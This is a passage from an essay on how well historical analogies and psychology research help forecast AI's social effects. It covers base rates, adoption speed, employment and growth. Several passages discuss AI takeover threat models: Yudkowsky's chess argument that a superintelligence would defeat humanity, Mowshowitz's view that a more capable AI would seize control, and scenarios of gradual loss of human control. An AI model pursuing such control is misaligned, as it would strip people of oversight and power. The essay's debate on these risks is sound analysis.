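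Ward later tested where the borrowed features came from. Thirty students listed the first 20 animals that came to mind. Another 71 people drew an alien animal and then wrote down what had influenced them, and 45 of them named particular animals from Earth. These tended to be the animals the first group had thought of most readily, and urging people to be as creative as possible did not remove this tendency.

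Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, object that such instructions lead people towards familiar examples, because the word "animal" makes them think of animals they know. Dennis and Little cite a 1997 experiment by Ward and Sifonis in which some people had to draw an alien animal and others "a living thing". The second group's drawings were more varied, and many lacked the standard features of animals. The wording may not have been the only reason, because people also described their creatures before drawing them.

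To avoid familiar categories, Dennis and Little showed 113 students sets of four coloured blobs and asked them to draw another member of the same group. The most common response was to copy one of the blobs. Students who had to explain their thinking before and during the drawing copied less and invented more. However, all of these students had also seen a set with one odd blob in it, so we can't tell whether explaining would help without the odd blob.

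Ward's results help to explain why William Preece compared the telephone with messenger boys and why Vannevar Bush stored his linked documents on microfilm. They don't show that adapting the familiar leads to bad forecasts, because no one knows what alien animals look like, and real ones may have eyes and legs. Alexander Graham Bell reasoned from gas mains and his successors reasoned from the telegraph, so they all adapted something familiar, as Ward's students did. Bell picked a better model, but the experiments don't show how a forecaster can do that.

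#### Do people expect to stay as they are?

People may also treat their present tastes as permanent, which would make it hard to imagine what anyone will want from a new technology. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate their personalities. They then asked some to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 18-year-olds expected to change less over the next decade than 28-year-olds reported having changed over the previous one.

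The same thing happened when 2,717 people were asked about their values, and 7,130 about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies. In a last study, with 170 people, participants offered more for a concert by their current favourite band in ten years' time than others would pay to see an old favourite now, which suggests they were offering too much.

People may exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that data on actual change would make the effect easier to believe. The original paper partly addressed this with data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, their two sets of answers agreed at 0.52. For the paper's own participants, the figure was 0.51 for the change they remembered and 0.65 for the change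 they predicted. They therefore seem to have remembered past change fairly accurately but predicted too little future change.

That comparison was between different people who had taken different tests. Quoidbach and colleagues had recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television show, and about 80 percent were women. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed the same individuals over time, 155 students for a year and 203 for the four months around their graduation. People again predicted less change than they later remembered, but the difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. Compared with what the tests recorded, they underestimated future change by 0.72 standard deviations and past change by 0.51. Their predictions were wrong mostly because they expected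 to improve and overlooked the chance of getting worse.

Even these figures probably overstate how much people changed. Answers to a personality test vary from one sitting to the next even when personality doesn't, and the researchers' method counts that variation as change. When Molouki and colleagues gave one of their short tests to another group twice within two weeks, the scores correlated at about 0.8 instead of 1.

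Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem with the questions about favourites. Suppose that each of your five favourites has a 30 percent chance of changing. The best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no changes. Yet if the changes are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one favourite will change, so someone can expect to change without knowing how. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same gap.

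The effect therefore seems real but smaller than its name suggests, and it may have little to do with forecasting society. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people don't hold this belief about others, and forecasters mostly predict what other people will do. The effect might help explain why Keynes thought people would soon have nearly everything they needed, but not why Seaborg failed to foresee working women, since he wasn't forecasting his own life.

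### What gets remembered

The failed forecasts that people repeat are usually about devices and uses, because one quotable sentence can make such a failure funny. William Orton, for example, supposedly called the telephone an electrical toy. When forecasters failed to foresee the suburban supermarket, they left no such sentence to quote. The anecdotes therefore make forecasts of devices look worse than they were and leave out many failures to foresee new kinds of organisation. The real gap between the levels could be wider than the table suggests.

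Hindsight makes forecasts of institutions look better than they were, because people who know the outcome pick out Filippo de Strata and H. G. Wells from their forgotten contemporaries. But it also makes other successful forecasts seem too obvious to notice, as had happened to Bell's letter about the telephone network by 1910.

Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, predicting in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, though the prediction is often attributed to him. IBM traces the story to its shareholders' meeting in April 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for one model, the IBM 701, which rented for at least $12,000 a month. The company had shown its plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. Watson Jr. told the story because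 the trip had gone so well. The actual forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, but it covered only one expensive machine and one trip.

Stories about what inventors intended can be wrong. Jedlička repeats the popular account that the internet was mainly meant to survive a nuclear attack, but ARPA built its network so that researchers could share computers. Anyone who believes the nuclear account will misjudge how far the internet's uses departed from its builders' plans.

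To avoid judging forecasters only by the forecasts that happened to survive, researchers can grade a list written before the outcome, as Richard Albright did with Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. But such lists mostly cover technology. Without a similar list for firms, laws and customs, any comparison between forecasts of these and forecasts of technology has to rely on whatever survived.

### Picturing AI beyond the device and its uses

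No one seems to have tested experimentally whether forecasters do better once they know about this pattern, but some writers have tried to think about AI at the levels where forecasts have been weakest.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that even people who expect human-level AI to arrive soon picture it only as a very smart assistant who works around the clock. We would expect this from Ward's line of research. In a related experiment, people gave imaginary aliens a more human shape when told that the aliens were intelligent.

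Patel instead asks what would happen if workers were software that a firm could copy. A company could train one superb engineer at great expense and run a million copies, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace its 30,000 middle managers and pass everything they learned to a central version that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". Talent would stop being scarce, and the main cost would be computing power. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on mega-Sundar's thinking alone, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

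Patel also uses the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because organising work inside them is often cheaper than buying it on the market. If copies of the same AI can share what they know almost perfectly, organising work inside a firm becomes cheaper still, and firms should grow. He doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy, since a firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to detect bad plans. He expects the conflict between shareholders and chief executives to get worse, because the chief executive would know everything while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

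This resembles the reasoning that worked for the atomic bomb, because it starts from one important property and follows the consequences. Patel is also suitably modest, giving his picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. But like Ward's students, he began with a familiar example, and his future still contains Google, its shareholders and the US competition regulator. If copying made firms as powerful as he thinks, voters and governments would probably want to change the rules on who may own them. One reader of the essay asked who would buy the products Google advertises if AI had taken people's jobs. Patel also assumes the copies would all work faithfully for the company. Even if they did, a mistake in Pichai's judgement would be repeated 30,000 times.

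*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all reduce a mass of information to something that people can use. A price, for instance, lets a buyer act on what thousands of producers know without talking to any of them. Each of these earlier systems later acquired safeguards to limit its harm. Print got editors, peer review and libel law, and markets got deposit insurance and securities regulators. People inside and outside the industries had to campaign for these safeguards.

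The comparison gives forecasters better questions than how clever AI will be. One is whether AI will make culture more uniform, since models work best on what is common in their training data. Another is how the companies that own the models will pay writers. Farrell and colleagues don't predict the answers, so nobody can judge how well they forecast institutional change.

"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" argued that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power would not change this. That claim has aged badly, because AI agents have since carried out long tasks with little supervision. The paper's comparison of large models with print, markets and bureaucracies can still hold, but it is less complete than it seemed, because an AI agent can place an order or apply for a permit and print cannot.

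Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi went further in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, writing that it is "impossible to predict the consequences" of AI's collision with society, though scholars can study them as they happen. This is too strong as a general rule about technology, because the Franck committee predicted an arms race before the first atomic test. It may still be true of AI, which involves far more people than the bomb did and has no single property that obviously matters most.

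Jedlička argues that two papers from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, repeat the mistake Seaborg made with his robot maid. In both, people gradually lose control of their societies as AI takes over work, culture and government. He objects that feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, while the public stays passive. People have fought back against new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

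He also suggests that the upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", could come before the technology. If enough people believe that superintelligence is close, they may force governments to stop it, or rush to build it first. The forecast would then change the outcome it predicted, as President Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons may have done.

Jedlička's criticism does not apply to all AI scenarios. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes conflict between the United States and China. By his own account, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. He and they therefore disagree about whether resistance would work, and his examples give mixed support to the idea that it would. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so a forecaster in 1811 who ignored them might still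 have been right about the spread of factories. The Hollywood writers, however, did win limits on how studios may use AI.

Jedlička also does not predict how people will respond to AI. They might grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or resent AI and organise against it, and responses might differ between countries. Almost any outcome would fit this account. Forecasters would have to specify which group will act, what it will demand, and whether it will get it to make a prediction that could be proved wrong. Jedlička acknowledges that he has not provided a full procedure for building scenarios.

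## Do historical comparisons strengthen or weaken AI forecasts?

Historical comparisons should make us less confident in detailed forecasts of a world with advanced AI, but they can make us more confident in a forecast based on a process that worked in the past and still applies to AI. People debating AI often go further and treat a past technology as evidence that AI will probably turn out safe or dangerous.

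People use historical comparisons for at least three purposes, and a comparison can be useful for one but useless for another. The first is to widen uncertainty. Few people foresaw what printing would do, so perhaps we should be less sure about AI. The second is to supply a base rate by counting past inventions and how many of them ended in catastrophe. The third is to suggest a mechanism. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before electric motors paid off, so we might ask what firms will have to rearrange for AI.

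### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He therefore recommends responding to predictions that AI will probably destroy humanity with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also distrusts how people reach such predictions, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a changed world would function, so people who talk about the distant future for long enough tend to become pessimistic.

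Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge". He thinks the stability Americans are used to will end whether or not they build AI, and that China might build it first. Cowen would still choose a world with printing, even though it contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He also supports research on making AI safe and has funded some.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Not knowing what it would do would reassure nobody. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 percent chance would not make the danger small either. We could always lengthen the list, and splitting "they want to trade" into fifty versions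 would not make trade more likely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Cowen that he would not board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. If he had to fly eventually, he would work on aircraft safety first. He also thinks that not knowing a superintelligent machine's aims is a reason to worry more. In his view, the world suits people because they are the most capable planners in it. If something more capable took control, most of the aims it might have would leave no particular place for us.

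Alexander is right that uncertainty does not imply safety. But the effects of stopping AI development are uncertain too, so someone could accept everything Alexander says about the starship and still think that stopping would be worse. Cowen is comparing these two courses, and he cannot do that while remaining agnostic. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", which is itself a forecast of its long-term effects. Mowshowitz's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that machines will take control, and many of his opponents dispute that.

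Cowen's historical premise is also too strong, as Filippo de Strata's warning about printed Bibles shows. And it is easy to choose printing now that we know how it turned out, which someone deciding in 1450 whether to allow it could not have known.

Cowen had been more worried by an uncertain danger in March 2020, when he described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its early spread, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that most of the world does not change quickly. He wasn't sure which group was wiser, but said his concerns were rising. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to argue that governments should prepare for some dangers before they have a reliable base rate. It acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid was also an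 easier case than AI, because anyone could see the number of infections growing.

### Two base rates for the same event

Alexander also showed how easily someone could find a base rate to support either side. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since the beginning of agriculture and none has killed everyone, so he put that rate at about 0 percent. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and in Alexander's telling it wiped out its predecessor every time, so he put that rate at about 100 percent.

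The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids such extremes when the record is short. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, its chance of occurring on the next trial under the rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing the outcome, and that all values of that chance were equally likely before the first trial.

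| Reference class | Cases (*n*) | Extinctions (*s*) | Calculation | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102 | 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14 | 93% |

The second answer is about 95 times the first, although both calculations are correct and concern the same event. More careful counting would not make them agree. With a thousand inventions, the first answer falls to 0.1 percent, and with only three successor species, the second is still 80 percent.

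A forecaster could compromise by weighting the two classes. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI belongs with the inventions and a 10 percent chance that it belongs with the species, her estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10 percent. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the species class, which she thinks is probably the wrong one. If she raises the weight on species to 35 percent, her estimate becomes 33 percent, which is also Alexander's figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, though he did not calculate it this way.

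Her estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much she thinks AI resembles a new species. Neither set of past cases shows how close that resemblance is, so she would have to look at AI itself, for example at whether AI systems pursue aims of their own and whether people can reliably stop them.

Both sets of cases have other problems. Anyone counting inventions that caused human extinction will find none, however dangerous the inventions were, because an extinction would leave nobody to count. The species cases differ from AI because none of these species designed its successor. Some may not have been replaced by a rival at all. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both lived in East Africa for several hundred thousand years, which doesn't look like a quick conquest. Other early species may have died out for unrelated reasons or gradually evolved into their successors.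 If only six of the twelve cases were real replacements, Laplace's rule gives 7/14, or 50 percent.

Alexander used both figures to illustrate what some writers call "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's set of cases with its own, and did not intend either as a serious estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI risk has no useful reference class and that policymakers should not rely on estimates of its probability. The AI Futures Project replies that two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss as speculative. It accepts that the risk from AI is harder to estimate, but sees this as a difference of degree.

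### Experiments with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether analogies help people forecast more ordinary events. They asked experts to predict what people would decide in eight conflicts. Experts who used only their own judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers.

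These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not improve accuracy.

The 60 percent figure probably exaggerates the benefit of finding a second analogy, because an expert who can recall two similar conflicts, and took part in one of them, may know more about such conflicts. The experts' confidence was no guide to their accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, in a related study of unaided forecasts, 28 percent of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of the 35 low-confidence ones.

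These results probably don't apply to transformative AI. The experts had to choose among a few possible decisions in familiar kinds of dispute, whereas nobody has direct experience of anything close to transformative AI or can list all the possible outcomes. Requiring forecasters to write down several analogies before drawing a conclusion might still help, because they would find it harder to use only the one that suits them.

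Forecasting from analogies still depends on choosing and describing them fairly. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong later applied their method to global warming, which they treated as the latest in a series of alarms about environmental harm. They found 26 earlier alarms that had won support from scientists, politicians and the media. The statistician Andrew Gelman examined the two he knew about in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). One concerned radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had recorded the warning as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon exposure reduces deaths.

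A reader of Gelman's post noticed that none of the 26 warnings had been counted as accurate. Laplace's rule would then give the next warning a 1/28 chance of being right, or less than 4 percent, but that low figure would mostly reflect how the cases had been graded. Gelman also objected that radon could harm only a limited number of people, whereas global warming could affect everyone. He was still willing to learn about large risks from small ones, provided the forecaster made the extrapolation an explicit part of the model.

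### Electricity and the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use history to suggest a mechanism for how AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Researchers first invent a method, companies then build products with it, individuals decide whether to use them, and finally organisations and laws have to adapt. Faster progress at the first stage does not remove the delays at the others. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI will have small effects.

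Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is the slow electrification of factories, and they think something similar is happening with AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reports that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. People use AI much more now, but these figures show how long a capability can be available before many people use it.

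The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because each had to buy it, install it and train its staff. Doctors could start asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for their hospital. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The questions were different, so both figures could be right, but the two sides disagree about how much AI is used now as well as about its future.

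*AI 2027* also predicts that AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter most. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without a new building or a regulator's permission. If that research produces better AI, that AI could help other organisations adopt it. This is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, because a dynamo could not redesign the factory that used it.

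Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI would still face limits outside the AI itself. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades partly because they had to gather experience on real roads without killing people. Their opponents point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so future AI might also need much less experience. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself repeatedly. In 2025 they thought this was nowhere near happening. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up that makes that judgement look less secure, although they may well overestimate it.

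So far, the comparison with electricity fits the economy as a whole well, since productivity has grown at an ordinary rate, but it is much less convincing for AI companies, which have little to rebuild before they can use AI.

#### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

History also seems reassuring about employment, because earlier machines led to many new jobs. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that this time AI could do the new jobs as well. If AI did everything better than people, and took over any job it did better, then every new job would go to AI, however many it created.

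The second assumption is not always true. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still keep him, because an hour of surgery is worth far more than an hour of typing. If computing power is scarce, people might keep some jobs that AI could do better. But their wages could be very low, and they might lose the jobs if computing power became cheap enough. The past is reassuring only if we have some reason to think that people will remain better or cheaper at something.

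#### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Different past technologies also suggest different effects on economic growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread, but growth then returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo prompted a long series of further inventions, and the microscope improved research, so both affected growth for much longer.

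Suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5 percent a year. If AI resembles the light bulb, it might raise productivity by a total of 10 percent over ten years and then add nothing more. If it resembles the microscope, it might permanently raise annual growth to 2.5 percent.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | +16% | +56% |
| AI like the light bulb | +28% | +72% |
| AI like the microscope | +28% | +110% |

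After ten years, we could hardly tell from the productivity figures which comparison was right. We could learn more by checking whether researchers were making discoveries faster. A comparison that suggests a mechanism is therefore useful even when we don't know if it is correct, because we can use it to decide what to look for.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Some people who expect AI to be dangerous accept that we cannot predict how events will unfold, but think we can still predict how they will end. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. You can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if you could, you would play as well as he does. But you can predict that he will beat you. Yudkowsky argues that we could likewise expect a superintelligent machine to defeat us without knowing how.

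Vernor Vinge had made a similar claim in 1983, when he called the coming of superhuman intelligence inevitable. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he said the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Although he was sure the change would come, he compared our chances of understanding what followed to those of a goldfish.

People sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but outcomes are not always easier to predict than the steps towards them. The Franck Report predicted a nuclear arms race without knowing that spies would help the Soviet Union catch up. H. G. Wells also reasoned from the power of atomic bombs, but he wrongly expected world government.

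The chess example is persuasive because we know a lot about chess. The rules are fixed, both players want to win, and everyone agrees on what winning means. We also have excellent base rates. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 91 percent of the points. To apply the example to AI, we would first need to know that there will be a contest and that one side will be much stronger in every way that matters. People might also have other AI systems on their side.

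Yudkowsky would reply that we don't need to know a superintelligence's exact goal, since more resources and fewer opponents would help it achieve almost any goal. The prediction then depends less on details, but it still requires the machine to pursue some goal so single-mindedly that it treats people as obstacles. Whether AI systems will behave like that depends on how developers train them, and we can't infer it from a grandmaster's success at chess.

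Predicting that something will happen is also much easier than predicting when. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that human-level AI would need about 10 trillion calculations a second and would arrive by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed before then, but human-level AI did not arrive. He had extrapolated the hardware well, but the date also depended on how quickly researchers would learn to use it.

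### How AI may differ from every precedent

A difference between AI and an earlier technology undermines a comparison between them only if it affects whatever produced the earlier result. AI's newness alone isn't enough, since all technologies differ from earlier ones.

AI could differ from past technologies in how fast it brings change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

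If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, people would not think ten times as fast, and elections would not come ten times as often. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Past societies often coped with new technologies by making mistakes and slowly correcting them, as printers did with errors in their texts, but that might take too long when technology changes so quickly.

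They argue for such a speed-up by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much useful work as the year before. If AI now does 1 unit of research for every 100 that people do, then after two years AI would do 625 units and people about 108.

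More effort does not guarantee equally rapid progress. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, as discoveries become harder to make. This alone would not stop an acceleration, since effort growing by about 5.5 percent a year would offset it. Experiments are a more serious obstacle. If experiments that cannot be sped up take half the time in a field, even instantaneous thinking would only double the pace. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to save at least nine-tenths of the total time, perhaps by making many experiments unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields such as drug development than in mathematics.

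AI may also differ from earlier technologies because it can invent things. The makers of electric motors had to wait for other people to design suitable machine tools, but AI might design the complementary inventions it needs. That could make the delay shorter than the one that followed electrification, which weakens the case for slow change. AI's inventions would also make its effects harder to foresee, since forecasters have often missed effects that depended on a later invention.

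An even larger difference is that AI can make decisions. De Strata worried about what printers would publish, but their presses could not choose texts. If firms and governments let AI make important choices, forecasters will have to predict those choices too. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raises a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

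The best precedents for AI may be cases where people relied on agents with different interests, rather than earlier technologies. A merchant in 1500, for example, had to trust an agent in Lisbon whose interests differed from his own. People developed audits, contracts and courts to deal with that problem, and these suggest useful questions about AI, such as who can inspect its decisions. But the comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a human agent, could copy itself many times and would not be deterred by the threat of prison.

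In *Technological revolutions*, Nick Bostrom (2007) argues that it is hard to judge a technological revolution at its beginning, partly because its long-term effects are unpredictable and partly because they depend on what people decide to do. The revolution may also change culture, and perhaps human nature. Many Europeans in 1470 would have regarded lasting Protestant churches as a disaster, but most of their descendants accept them. If AI changes people's values as much, we could predict its effects correctly and still misjudge how the people living with them would feel.

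### Disagreements about how history works

Fisher and Severini think that disagreements about AI's future come more from people's views of history than from their technical knowledge. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics are willing to predict the distant future but expect less change, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful predictions that far ahead.

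According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions, whether or not they realise it. Can a machine be intelligent? How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology? And will innovation speed up, continue at about the same pace, or stall?

People have long disagreed about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology eventually levels off but new ones replace it, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis replied that growth under competition always follows an S-shaped curve and reaches a limit.

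Early data can't easily settle their dispute. Suppose one quantity doubles every year, and another starts out growing at almost the same rate but cannot exceed 1,000:

| Years | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

For the first five years the two curves are almost identical, and measurement errors would hide the difference. A forecaster therefore needs some other reason to expect a limit, and also has to guess where it is. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

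Fisher and Severini say that scientific proof cannot answer their three questions. That is true, but evidence can make some answers much less plausible. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI that learns from people will not do better than people when there is no good information about the right outcome. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people could not. This narrows the range of tasks to which Acemoglu's argument might apply, but it does not refute him, because a computer can check whether a proof is right.

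A belief about history can help bring about what it predicts. If companies and governments think that general AI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage, they have a strong reason to race. Historical comparisons can encourage this race by making the next great transition seem certain, or discourage it by reminding people that governments have sometimes restrained a technology, as they did with nuclear weapons.

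Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* looks for points on which the two sides agree. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual economic growth. Both teams have taken part in efforts to choose indicators that could show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think better measurement of the present should come first, since people who cannot agree on how fast AI is spreading now are unlikely to settle a dispute about 2035.
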